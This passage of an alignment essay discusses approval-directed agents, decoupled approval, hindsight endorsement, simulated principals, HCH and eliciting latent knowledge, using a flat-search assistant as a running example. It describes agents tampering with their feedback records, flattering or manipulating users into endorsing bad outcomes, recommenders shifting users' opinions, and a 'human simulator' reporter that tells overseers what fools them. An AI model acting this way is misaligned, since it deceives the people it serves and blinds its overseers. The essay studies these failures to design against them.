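A judge can also miss what a plan does besides its stated job. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI writes a program that solves Rubik's Cubes and also makes the computer's memory emit mobile-phone signals. It is easy to check that the program solves cubes but much harder to check that it does nothing else. Christiano would use an overseer that is smarter than the agent and can examine its reasoning. He regards building one as a hard, unsolved problem.

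The flat search is an easy case for approval because the assistant can explain the damp, the rent and the journey to work in a few sentences. To judge the nanotechnology, a person would first need to learn the subject, and the agent might be the only teacher available.

### Pride and imagined approval

Byrnes doesn't believe Christiano's methods of building up overseers would work. He still wants to save the idea of approval-directed agents, and he thinks human pride shows that a capable mind can work this way. For example, a man who is proud of his honesty and admires someone who prizes honesty would love to hear his hero praise him. He could get that praise by tricking his hero into thinking him honest. If the trick worked, the real hero would be impressed, but the hero he imagines while considering the plan is appalled by it. The plan feels bad now, so he is unlikely to go through with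 it.

In the four cases, the imagined hero corresponds to the present human who scores the plan. The imagined hero also protects the real one from being deceived. Byrnes thinks pride feels good because of an innate drive he calls "Approval Reward". He admits that other motives can outweigh this drive, and he doesn't know whether the analogy leads to a safe AI.

Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to AI alignment discussions, asked what would keep imagined approval tied to anything real. If it drifts away from what is actually good, no feedback corrects it. Dai added that people who work on philosophy and long-term strategy seem to seek the approval of other living people, and that he couldn't think of any who mainly sought approval from fictional or historical figures.

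Byrnes answered that he wasn't offering a plan. He said some people act on their self-image even when they are sure that nobody will find out, or that those they love will despise them for it. If a few people sometimes do this, a brain can do it, and he can try to learn how. This supports using pride as proof that such a motive is possible, but it doesn't solve Dai's problem. The man may be wrong about what his hero values, just as the assistant that chose plan E was wrong to believe that the woman still worked at her old office.

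### Feedback that the action can corrupt

One correction is to ask the real person from time to time and train on the answers, but the agent may influence those answers. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the rating comes after the action, so the action may have changed the judge or the record of the rating. A person could instead rate each proposed action before the agent carries it out, but the agent would have to wait at every step.

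In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) propose a way to avoid the wait. At each step, the agent independently draws two actions from its policy, meaning its current probabilities of choosing each action. It carries out one action and asks for a rating of the other, then learns only from that rating.

Suppose the assistant can send the woman an honest listing, which she would rate 4, or a flattering message, which she would rate 1. The flattery puts her in such a good mood that she adds 5 points to whatever she rates next. If the assistant currently sends each half the time, the average recorded ratings are as follows.

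| Action rated | Rating the action it took | Rating a separately drawn action |
|---|---|---|
| Honest listing | 4 | 4 + 2.5 = 6.5 |
| Flattering message | 1 + 5 = 6 | 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 |

In the first column, flattery gets the higher rating. In the second, her good mood is equally likely to raise either rating, so the listing keeps its true lead of 3 points.

The proof works the same way. The recorded rating of the queried action k is δ(k) + c, where δ(k) is the true approval and c is the corruption caused by the action the agent took. One of the two algorithms changes the policy in proportion to

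(δ(k) + c) · ∇ log π(k)

where π(k) is the probability of choosing k, and the gradient ∇ gives the direction of change that makes k more likely. Because the agent drew the two actions independently, c contributes E[c] · E[∇ log π(k)] on average. The second factor is always zero, so the corruption drops out. This removes the reward for tampering without requiring the judge to recognize tampering.

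Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a 3D virtual world where an agent collected apples. The world stored the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, and the agent could push the blocks. They counted an episode as tampering if the true and recorded feedback ever differed by more than 10. The results for one task were:

| How the agent learned | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
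|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action it took | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that it could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came before decoupling. The approval signal already reflected long-term results, so the agent only had to maximize its next rating. A later method called MONA relies on the same short-sightedness. Such an agent had no reason to seek out the blocks, and tampered only when it came across them on its way to the apples. Decoupling reduced tampering to the rate of an agent that gained nothing from tampering. With a second learning algorithm, decoupling cut tampering from 26% to 12%. The detector failed because the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

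The judge in this experiment was a neural network that had learned the task from the true rewards, so its ratings were accurate and the agent could corrupt only the record of them. The experiment doesn't test plan C, in which the judge sincerely approves of a bad action because she lacks a fact.

The proof also assumes that tampering affects the ratings of all actions equally. Uesato and colleagues say this is too strong for many real settings, because some actions, which they call "self-aggrandizing", raise their own ratings. Suppose the flattering message adds 5 points only when the assistant asks the woman about flattery. If the assistant sends flattery a fraction p of the time, its average rating for flattery is 1 + 5p, which exceeds the listing's 4 once p is above 0.6. An assistant that starts below that threshold would learn to flatter less, while one that starts above it would learn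 to flatter more. Uesato and colleagues suspect that their guarantee can still hold if such actions are rare enough. The messages in plan D would be a hard case, because they make the woman fonder of one damp flat without changing her opinion of the others.

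## Following the judgment a person gives after the result

Someone who judges a plan in advance can only judge what they expect to happen. Suppose a man with a sore shin asks an assistant to prepare him for a marathon ten weeks away, and it advises him to stop running for six weeks and get a scan. He has trained since autumn and the shin only aches, so he would rate the advice a 2, but he follows it. The scan shows a stress fracture that more running could have turned into a full break. By spring he is walking without pain, and he rates the same advice a 9.

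An AI that follows *hindsight endorsement* aims for the 9. The argument for this is that the man learned more between the two ratings. He has now lived with the result and seen the scan, so he no longer depends on the assistant's forecast, which might have exaggerated the danger. He was also sure that missing the race would ruin his spring, and he found that it didn't. Even the considered, fully informed rating that Christiano wanted would have lacked this fact, because nobody knew it yet.

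Hindsight can also help a judge who knows less than the agent. A person who can't follow the design of a new water filter may still be able to test the water.

A rating given after the result partly measures luck, since the man might have given equally sensible advice a 3 if the scan had been clear. An assistant can allow for this by choosing the action with the highest expected rating. Suppose the chance of a fracture is 40%. Advice to rest would earn a 9 if there is a fracture and a 3 if there isn't, for an average of 5.4. Advice to keep running would earn a 0 if there is a fracture and an 8 if there isn't, for an average of 4.8. The assistant still has to estimate the chance of a fracture when it gives advice, even though the man will know the result when he rates it.

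### The parent's wager

The runner was free to ignore the advice. He would have more reason to complain if the assistant had cancelled his race entry without asking, even if he thanked it later. Gerald Dworkin discusses this kind of interference in *Paternalism* (1972), defining it roughly as limiting someone's liberty solely for that person's own good.

Dworkin starts with children, who lack some of the abilities that rational decisions require and face lasting dangers, so parents may restrict them and sometimes must. But the child should eventually come to see that the parents were right. Dworkin calls parental paternalism "a wager by the parent on the child's subsequent recognition" that the restrictions were wise, and he calls this later recognition "future-oriented consent".

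For adults, Dworkin asks what fully rational people would agree to beforehand, as insurance against their own lapses. His closest example to hindsight is a driver who knows the accident figures but thinks fastening a seat belt is too much trouble. Dworkin says that after a serious crash, the driver would admit the trouble hadn't been so bad. But predicting an injury is different from predicting how someone will come to weigh it, and Dworkin observes that people are more reluctant to allow interference when the disagreement is about values. The runner and his assistant mostly disagreed about a fact, since both wanted the shin to heal.

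John Stuart Mill, whose objections to paternalism Dworkin examines, gives some support for relying on hindsight. He thought people usually judge their own interests best, but made an exception for irrevocable decisions about the distant future. He trusted their judgment when it was "grounded on actual, and especially on present, personal experience".

Rosemary Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, took up Dworkin's remark about children and built a general theory on actual consent. Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, quotes her conditions, which require the person either to consent explicitly beforehand or to give *subsequent consent*. Subsequent consent means explicitly agreeing afterwards, or being disposed to agree when asked or given a relevant piece of information. A runner who was still angry only because he hadn't seen his scan would therefore count as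 consenting.

### Gratitude and permission

Van De Veer found it mysterious that a "yes" today could cancel a right the person held last month. He imagined thugs who knock out a traveller and so keep him off a plane that later explodes. The traveller may be grateful, but the thugs still assaulted him. Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, sides with the critics, arguing that a theft remains a theft if the owner later approves of it, and that rights would protect people poorly if everyone had to wait to see whether the person would later consent. On this view, a later "yes" is closer to forgiveness or approval than to consent.

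Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, replies that the critics have confused consent with gratitude. He takes consenting to mean not minding, in the sense of giving up any claim to compensation. Suppose a prankster throws your bag into a river, and neither of you knows that a poisonous scorpion has crawled into it. You can be glad about the result and still demand payment for the bag, in which case you haven't consented. People can also consent to things they don't want, such as dinner at a friend's favourite restaurant.

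Chwang then argues that the other objections apply equally to consent given beforehand. Wishful thinking can make a bad experience seem better in advance, just as nostalgia can make it seem better in memory. Both kinds of consent can also fail through bad luck if we judge people by what actually happened. Lightning might kill the person before they can agree afterward, which would seem to leave the interference unjustified, and a surgeon might operate on a patient who refused, after someone has faked the patient's agreement. Neither kind of consent fails this way if we judge people by what they reasonably expected.

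The second standard suits an assistant better because an assistant always acts on what it expects. Chwang accepts that under this standard the authority to act comes from the justified expectation of consent, and the consent itself adds nothing. This seems to imply that a sufficiently good predictor wouldn't need anyone's permission.

Sun (2025), in *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?*, gives a case against following the later judgment. A patient needs surgery on a broken nose and clearly refuses any cosmetic work. The surgeon, who is very good at predicting what patients will like, does the cosmetic work anyway, and the patient loves his new nose. Sun says the surgeon still seriously wronged him. Sun also imagines a patient who is upset at first but doesn't press charges, and who stops minding after a few years. Chwang's view implies that the surgeon did nothing wrong, which Sun finds implausible.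 Sun's objection draws on a warning, inspired by Elizabeth Harman (2009) in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, about justifying an act on the grounds that someone will later be glad of it.

Sun's argument is about serious interference with people's bodies, and Sun allows that different norms may govern property. But the example shows that a later "yes" can be good evidence about a result without giving anyone permission to bring it about. An assistant that signs a lease the woman has refused may be right that she will love the flat, but it still lacks her permission to sign.

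A person's later objection doesn't always show that an intervention was wrong, either. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* discusses rescuers who stop a man from crossing an unsafe bridge. If he condemns them afterwards, they were still justified so long as they didn't know he would object, but they may not stop him again.

### Consent that the interference produced

Carter recognized that someone might manufacture the consent they were counting on. According to Phipps-Morgan's *Autonomy and Paternalism* (2012), Carter requires that the interference itself not cause the later consent. The person who interferes may not brainwash the subject, distort their desires or beliefs, or withhold relevant information to obtain consent.

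Plan D in the flat search shows why she needs this restriction. Suppose the messages that make the woman glad of her damp flat are all true. They point out the money she is saving, the charm of old brick and the kindness of the neighbours. She knows about the damp by now because she lives with it. Her endorsement is sincere and she would repeat it next year, but the assistant manufactured it. The assistant scores 9 for sending the messages and would have scored 8 for finding her a sound flat, so if it is scored on her later endorsement, it has no reason to prefer the search.

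Carter's restriction ought to rule this out, but it is hard to apply without already knowing which influences are legitimate. The part about withheld information is the easiest to apply, because someone can give her the facts and ask again. But a ban on consent caused by the interference, taken literally, excludes too much. The runner is grateful because he rested, and a child whose parents made her practise the piano may love music because of the practice. So the restriction has to depend on the word "distort", and applying that word requires knowing what an undistorted desire would be.

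Chwang suggests treating brainwashing as a change of mind and asking which opinion should count. The opinion from before the brainwashing surely counts for more. This helps with the woman, because she disliked damp on Monday. But no child has an opinion from before her upbringing, whether she is raised in a cult or raised well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights* points out that an upbringing shapes the values by which the adult will judge how well her life is going. Philosophers still disagree about how far parents may shape their children's values. Hohl (2025), in *Is It Morally Permissible for Parents to Attempt to Convince Their Children*, describes influential liberal accounts that deny parents any right to do so intentionally.

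For such cases Chwang looks at what caused the consent. He considers brainwashing illegitimate because it bypasses the person's reason, but he leaves open which other causes are acceptable. Carter's restriction can therefore exclude lies and brainwashing, but it is unclear whether it also excludes true messages that are chosen for their effect and sent every day for weeks.

A designer could try to prevent the influence instead of judging it. For example, the designer could require the assistant to say nothing about the flat for six months, then have someone else ask for the rating. This would stop plan D, but it would also stop the assistant from telling the woman how to cure the damp. Her circumstances can also change what she wants, even if the assistant says nothing.

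### Sour grapes

The philosopher Jon Elster examined changes of this sort in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox's contentment can't justify keeping the grapes from him, since he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them. But if we judged a society by whether it gives people what they want, we would conclude that keeping the grapes from him does him no harm.

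Elster calls such wants *adaptive preferences*. They form without the person intending it, unlike those of someone who deliberately trains himself to want less. They also differ from preferences that come from learning. If the grapes came within reach, the fox would want them again, but someone who had eaten grapes and disliked them still wouldn't want them.

An assistant could benefit from this without persuading anyone. If it let every other listing lapse, the woman might decide that she had never cared about dry walls. Elster's distinction suggests testing this by offering her the sound flat again at no cost. If she takes it, her contentment was probably an adaptation. If she refuses, she may have learned that she likes where she lives, or the messages may have worked. The test can expose sour grapes, but the woman in plan D might pass it by refusing the flat.

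### Which self should judge

People's values also change on their own, so someone may judge a result by different values from those they held when they requested it. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a young nobleman with socialist ideals who will inherit a fortune. As Sun retells the story, he expects to grow more conservative, so he signs a document giving the inheritance to the peasants. Only his wife can revoke it, and he makes her promise never to do so, even if he asks. In middle age, he asks her to revoke it. Parfit argues that she may plausibly see herself as committed to two different people, the young man who received her promise and the husband now asking her to break it.

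Under hindsight endorsement, the older man's judgment always decides. A theory that says people do well when they get what they want would not settle the matter either. *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being*, a paper on such theories, notes that it is unclear whether a desire counts if the person doesn't have it when the desired thing happens.

A variation on the story of Odysseus comes closer to plan D. In the original, he has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The philosopher Tom Dougherty, whose example Sun discusses, imagines "Subtle Sirens" whose song permanently changes what listeners want without driving them mad. After hearing it, Odysseus calmly and rationally asks to give up his old goals and spend his life listening. Dougherty thinks the crew must then untie him.

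If Dougherty is right, nobody should make the woman leave a flat she has come to love. But even if her present wishes should decide what happens to her next, they may not be a fair way to score the messages that produced them.

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) can be read as strengthening the case for hindsight. On the usual account, a rational chooser estimates how good each outcome would be for them. Paul argues that nobody can know what certain experiences are like before having them, and that some of these also change what a person cares about most. Her examples include becoming a vampire and having a first child. People facing such a choice don't know what the new life will be like to live, so they can't estimate its value on that basis, as the usual account requires. Paul suggests they can instead ask whether they want to discover who they would become.

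Having a child may be the only way to know parenthood well enough to judge it, but it also changes the person judging. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, rejects the claim that people can't imagine parenthood beforehand, and argues that a woman could in any case rely on what others tell her about its value. Harman also considers the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses because they are glad that their children exist. This gladness is reasonable, but it doesn't show that having children was the better choice, because the same woman might have been just as glad of a life without them. If she would give either life a 9 after living it, she can't use those ratings to choose between them.

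Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) proposes a compromise that treats a person's past, present and future selves somewhat like members of a group who disagree. The person gives each self's values a weight and chooses the option with the highest expected value on the weighted average. The weights can differ from person to person, and someone may give more weight to selves whose values are closer to their present ones.

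Suppose that on Monday, with all the facts, the woman would give plan D a 1 and plan B a 6. Six months later she would give D a 9 or B an 8. If her later ratings have weight w, the averages are

D: 1(1 − w) + 9w = 1 + 8w

B: 6(1 − w) + 8w = 6 + 2w

D wins when w is above five sixths. If every month of her life counts equally, one month before the move and six months after it are enough to put w above that threshold. She could protect herself by giving less weight to selves with unfamiliar values. But under the same rule, the runner would have to discount his later self, who found that he could be happy without racing.

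### Three ways a later "yes" goes wrong

If the woman says after six months that she is happy with her flat, she may still be missing facts that would change her mind. She knows what it is like to live there, but she doesn't know about the flats the assistant didn't show her. If it told her that nothing else was available, she might rate a mediocre flat a 7 because she was relieved to get it. Some harms also take longer than six months to appear. The remedy is to give her the missing facts and ask again, which is roughly the aim of training on simulated hindsight. However, someone other than the assistant may have to find those facts.

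More facts may not help if the assistant has changed her judgment. She could reread every message in plan D, learn why the assistant sent it, and still love the flat. To find out how the messages affected her, someone would need to know what she thought before they began, or estimate what she would think without them.

She may also say "yes" because changing the result would now cost her more than she would gain. Suppose that living somewhere dry is worth £250 a month to her and the sound flat costs £110 a month more than the damp one. Over a year's lease, the sound flat would have left her £1,680 better off. With six months remaining, moving would gain her only £840 and cost £1,000 in fees and removal vans. If the assistant asks whether she wants to move, she will say she would rather stay.

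Mill's one exception to his ban on paternalism involves an extreme case of this. As Dworkin recounts, Mill thought a person's voluntary choice is evidence that they can at least endure what they chose, but he would not enforce a contract by which a man sold himself into slavery. Such a man can't leave, so his staying is no evidence that he wants to stay. Chwang's test of not minding has a similar weakness, because a tenant may drop her complaint when a lawyer would cost more than she could win. The same worry arises in agency law when a principal ratifies, or approves afterwards, something an agent did without authority.

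It would be better to ask the woman whether she would choose the flat again, since the cost of leaving shouldn't affect her answer. But this only works for a while. If she stays because she can't afford to leave, she may decide by next winter that dry flats are stuffy, and then she will say "yes" to this question too.

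## Following what a model of the person would answer

Suppose someone had built a detailed model of the woman on Monday, before the assistant sent her any messages. By next winter she may be fond of her damp flat, but the model would still give it a low score. A model like this, used to predict a person's answer instead of asking them, is called a *simulated principal*.

The model is also much easier to consult than the person it models. A good enough model could rate a million plans within days and give each the considered, fully informed rating that Christiano wanted from his judge.

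If someone corrects the outdated model's information about the woman's job and adds the damp in plan C, plans E and C lose their lead and B comes first with a 6. Plan D gets only a 4 because the weeks of messages go to her, not to the model.

### Paying a recommender for predicted clicks

Researchers have studied this resistance to persuasion in systems that choose posts for a social media feed. A system rewarded for clicks can gain by changing its users' opinions, for example because an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt and colleagues, 2021) gives a general test for such incentives, using a diagram of causes and effects. An agent can have an incentive to control something only if a path runs from its decision, through that thing, to its reward. Here the path runs from the posts, through the user's opinions, to the clicks.

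One proposal is to reward the system for predicted clicks rather than actual ones, using a separately trained model of the user's preferences. The posts may still change the user's opinions, but the system no longer gains when they do. It still gains by choosing posts the user would like.

This works only if the model predicts what the original user would click on, leaving out any change of opinion caused by earlier posts. Suppose a new user clicks on 15% of gardening posts and 10% of angry political posts, but on 30% of the angry ones after seeing them for two weeks. A model trained on people who have already seen two weeks of angry posts will predict 30%, so the system will show more of them. If it is trained instead on people's first encounters with these posts, it will predict 10%, and the system will choose gardening posts. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest predicting the clicks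 each post would get if the system offered it alone. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the work, suggests gathering the data by showing each user only one post.

Most designers train on whatever click records they have. *Discovering Agents* (2022) shows that if posts began to influence people differently, those records would change, then the predictions, and then the system's choices. The system would be adapting to its own influence on people, even though the diagram of its reward looks safe.

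A recommender can also change people even when it has no incentive to. In a simulation described in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), users who got good recommendations became more active. An ordinary agent gradually drew in predictable users and made their tastes even more predictable. Removing the incentive to do this slowed the drift but didn't stop it. Preferences drifted faster when users saw the same topic often, as they do when recommendations are accurate.

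Keeping the original model is also a problem, because the person changes. The woman's model needs to learn about her new job, but it shouldn't learn her new fondness for damp if the assistant produced it. Researchers call a learning process *uninfluenceable* when nothing the AI does can alter the goal it is learning. Learning from her recent behaviour doesn't meet that definition once the assistant has been writing to her for a month. Someone has to sort the changes in her by cause, which was also the difficulty with Carter's ban on distorted desires.

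### A goal defined by an imaginary computation

Christiano had earlier tried to define an AI's entire goal through a simulated person. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes about advanced AI, uses the term "indirect normativity" for specifying a process that would work out the right goal, instead of writing the goal down. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, made such a process precise. In outline:

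1. Record how one person responds to a large number of inputs.
2. Define a model of that person as the simplest model that fits the record.
3. Imagine the model in a favourable simulated environment, with an enormously powerful computer and as much time as it needs.
4. Take the number that the simulated person finally outputs as the AI's utility, which the AI tries to make as large as possible.

The number can depend on what the AI does because the simulated person can use the computer to study the AI and its surroundings. The whole computation would take far too long to run, so the AI would have to reason about its result, much as a mathematician can prove things about a number without writing out its digits. It might start by noticing that watching or asking living people gives good evidence of what the simulated person would decide.

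Christiano claimed only that this was the first precise goal he knew of that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He didn't consider it an adequate solution to controlling AI. He later acknowledged a basic concern, that an AI might be able to acquire power without being able to reason about such an abstract definition.

Readers also noticed that if the simulated person studies the AI before choosing a number, the AI may be able to behave so that this person settles on a goal that is easy to maximize, even though the two never interact directly. One reply was that the simulated person should finish the definition without letting the AI's reasoning influence it, at least until they know how to allow that influence safely. But the safety of the design then depends on the simulated person's caution.

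### A human consulting copies of himself

In 2016 Christiano described a process that replaces the one very long session with many short ones. A person called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano named the process HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". He considered it his best precise definition of a person's enlightened judgment, but admitted that it had plenty of problems.

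Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment*, another of his essays, gives the mathematics behind a similar idea. Let J be a function that answers questions. Let R^J(Q) be the answer a person gives to question Q after a few days' work, during which they can put any other question to J. Then J represents the person's considered judgment if

J(Q) = R^J(Q) for every question Q

A few more days of thought with J's help would not change any of J's answers. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such J exists if its answers can be random.

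In chess, for example, a person who wants to know whether White can win from a position lists White's moves and asks J whether White wins after each one. The copy answering that question lists Black's replies and asks J about each of those. A copy given a checkmate position can see the result. If every copy is careful, and they can handle games that keep repeating positions, the first person gets a perfect answer without looking more than one move ahead.

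Christiano proposes approximating J with a powerful predictor. The predictor answers 99% of questions alone. The real person does the work for the remaining 1%, and that work becomes new training data. A million questions would still require 10,000 two-day sessions, which would take 55 years. Christiano says similar tricks could reduce the workload further.

His first version generated training questions at random, but almost every random string is gibberish, so a predictor could get 99.999% of them right and still fail on every question anyone cared about. He therefore has the predictor generate training questions that resemble the ones it predicts it will be asked.

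Some people may not be wise enough for the method to work. A four-year-old's considered judgment about political economy would probably be no better than their first reaction, however many copies of the child took part. Christiano thinks adults may have crossed a threshold, because they know to ask questions such as "How should I approach this?" That is plausible for chess, where each step is easy to check. But for a question like how to run a country, Yudkowsky's doubt about a crowd of people who each work for one day seems just as strong here.

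The equation can also have bad solutions. Christiano imagines a virus-like answer that makes anyone who reads it repeat it, whatever question they are working on. If J always returned this answer, every copy would repeat it, and J would satisfy the definition perfectly. He thinks such an extreme case is unlikely and suggests having copies check every step for errors. This helps if the checks remove errors faster than they add new ones.

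### Wanting what a wiser version would want

HCH gives a person more help but leaves them much as they are. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, went further and asked what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. He proposed that an AI should predict this for humanity as a whole and follow the wishes that converge.

In an example from LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Fred wants a diamond and picks box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's *decision* is box A, but his *volition* is box B, because he would pick it if he knew where the diamond was. Extrapolating a person's volition can also mean adding arguments they haven't considered, or knowledge of themselves. LessWrong describes someone who wants to outlaw green shoes and believes this comes from the goodness of their heart. If they could see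 a printout of their emotions, they would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and would change their mind.

When an assistant has guessed Fred's volition, the Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy favours warning him over simply handing him box B. Suppose the assistant is right 95% of the time about whether Fred would change his mind. If it acts on 1,000 guesses, it gets 50 wrong. For example, Fred might have promised the diamond to somebody else and want the empty box. If the assistant says "the diamond is in box B" each time, Fred can correct nearly all of those 50 errors, but he is briefly interrupted 1,000 times.

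Warnings work best when the person can check them. Fred can open the box to check, but he can't check what a far more intelligent version of himself would think. Arbital describes an AI that tells its user that a superhuman version of the user would want them to stare at a glowing spiral for two minutes, then asks whether this seems like a valid argument. Hearing the question might itself be harmful. Arbital also warns of "mindcrime", wrongdoing against minds inside a computer. If a model of the woman were detailed enough to have experiences, consulting it a million times would no longer be harmless.

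### The wording of the question and the size of the search

A good model of the woman is as sensitive to wording as she is, so a leading question would work on it too. If the assistant asked her the same thing in a thousand ways, she would notice and become suspicious. But the assistant can restart the model before each question, so if it is looking for a "yes", it can try every wording and keep the one that worked.

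The answer also depends on which facts the model receives. Nobody can give it every fact about a flat, so someone has to choose which to include, and that choice already relies on assumptions about what she cares about.

The simulated person may react to their situation as well as to the question. Christiano noticed this in his random-question scheme. If someone flips 100,000 coins and the results spell out a sensible question about scientific method, they may reasonably conclude that something suspicious is going on. Their answer would then reflect both their view of scientific method and their theory of what was happening to them.

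Searching makes any remaining errors worse. Suppose the woman would really give every plan a 5, and the model's predictions are off by random amounts with a standard deviation of 1. The highest prediction then grows with the number of plans compared:

| Plans compared | Highest predicted rating, on average | Her real rating |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 8.2 | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.9 | 5 |

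If someone added one plan that she would really rate 8, it would probably score highest in a pool with ten of the others, but not in a pool with a million. This is regressional Goodhart, and it doesn't require anyone to be deceptive. The numbers are for errors that are independent and equally large for every plan. If errors are larger for strange plans, the problem is worse.

Christiano suggests a partial remedy in Arbital's *Learn policies or goals?*. An approval-directed agent can treat its picture of the user's goals as an approximation, and depart from it when it predicts that the user would object to the result. This helps to the extent that objections are easier to predict than ratings, which may be true for gross errors such as a plan that kills someone.

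Christiano was less hopeful about separating people's goals from their mistakes. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers goals from behaviour, and some versions treat behaviour as partly rational and partly not, so that an AI can keep the rational part and improve on it. Extrapolating a person's wishes requires a similar division. Christiano didn't expect anyone to find a "right" way to make that division soon, and he wasn't sure that one exists.

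### The human simulator problem

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why it could be hard to tell the model of the person the truth about each plan when an AI understands the situation better than people do. In its example, an AI protects a diamond by operating the machinery of a vault. A predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each plan, people rate the forecast videos, and the AI carries out the plan whose video looks best. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, so that its video would still look perfect.

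To forecast that video accurately, the predictor must have taken the tampering into account. So Christiano and colleagues consider training a *reporter*, a part of the system that reads the predictor's internal workings and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can train it only on cases where they are sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases:

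- The *direct translator* puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

The direct translator and the human simulator disagree once a plan is good enough to fool people. The direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe, because a viewer would think so. If the trainers label some cases wrongly, training even favours the human simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

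Christiano and colleagues look for patterns that would expose the human simulator. Suppose a harmless-looking action leads to tampering 49% of the time and to a real defence of the diamond 1% of the time. The video then looks fine about half the time. A viewer who doesn't know what the action does, and thinks the two explanations equally likely, will split that half evenly. The human simulator therefore reports tampering 25% of the time and a safe diamond 25% of the time, but reports both together only 0.5% of the time. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide about 6% of the time. The direct translator reports them as unrelated, so trainers could penalize this unusually low overlap. But a bad reporter could learn which patterns the trainers check for and adjust its answers to remove them.

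The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes one of the further ideas from the contest that followed. A human simulator must do much the same calculations as a model that predicts human behaviour, so trainers could look for that resemblance.

A simulated principal is a human simulator by design. The assistant needs one to predict the woman's *judgment*, but it also needs a direct translator to supply the simulation with the facts. If the assistant's description of plan C contains only what she would believe from the listing, the simulated woman will approve of the damp flat, just as the real one did. More time to think won't help her, because the description doesn't mention the damp.

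### Whether the informed self is one person

Even with a perfect translator, someone must decide how much information to give the model of the person. The obvious answer is all of it, and some philosophers have defined a person's good as what a fully informed version of that person would want for them. Peter Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, describes a traveller named Lonnie who feels ill and wants milk. He is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the real Lonnie to drink clear fluids, and on Railton's account this makes clear fluids good for him. Philosophers call such an informed self an *ideal adviser*.

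David Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, objected that facts always come in some form, and that the form affects what people want. The woman could learn about the damp from a surveyor's figures, from photographs of mould or by spending a night in the bedroom. All three might convey the same fact but leave her with different desires. Asking what she would want if she knew about the damp doesn't specify which of these ways of learning about it counts.

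David Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that an adviser comparing whole lives would have to know what each life is like from the inside. But some lives depend on ignorance of the others, so someone who has lived in many different ways can't experience an Amish life as a person who has known no other would. The adviser could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but Sobel doubted that the adviser's judgment would then be reliable.

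In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Connie Rosati questioned whether the fully informed adviser has any authority over the woman. Taking in so much information might require abilities the woman lacks and change the adviser's character. The adviser might then despise things she loves. It isn't obvious why she should defer to the wishes of such a person just because they started out as her.

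For the flat search, these objections matter little. The model needs two or three facts, and any sensible way of presenting them leads to plan B. The objections matter much more when someone asks an AI whether to have children or leave a religion. Different ways of informing the model could produce different advisers, and whoever chose among those ways would largely be making the decision.

### How accurately anyone can predict a person

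Medicine has long relied on predicted answers. When a patient can't communicate, under the standard of *substituted judgment*, a relative or other surrogate tries to choose what the patient would have chosen. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Researchers asked both members of each pair about the same hypothetical treatments, while the patients could still speak for themselves, and compared their answers. Surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them or had already discussed treatment preferences with them.

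In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical "patient preference predictor" that would infer what a patient wants from what similar patients say they want. Nathaniel Sharadin replied in 2018 that this raises a problem familiar from law, where many people think it wrong to convict someone solely on statistics about a group. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes training a language model on the patient's own writing, such as emails and social media posts, along with other personal records. That answers part of Sharadin's objection, because the evidence would be about this patient. But a healthy person's messages to friends may be poor evidence of what they would want on a ventilator, and the model could predict the right choice for reasons the patient would reject.

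Researchers have also tested language models as "digital twins" of particular people. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. On questions from a national social survey, the model matched people's answers about 69% of the time. When the same people answered again two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers about 81% of the time, so the model was about 85% as accurate as the people themselves at reproducing their original answers.

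Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, got a similar result with 2,058 people who had each answered more than 500 questions. Their digital twins matched about 72% of the answers kept back for testing, and the people themselves matched about 82% when asked again.

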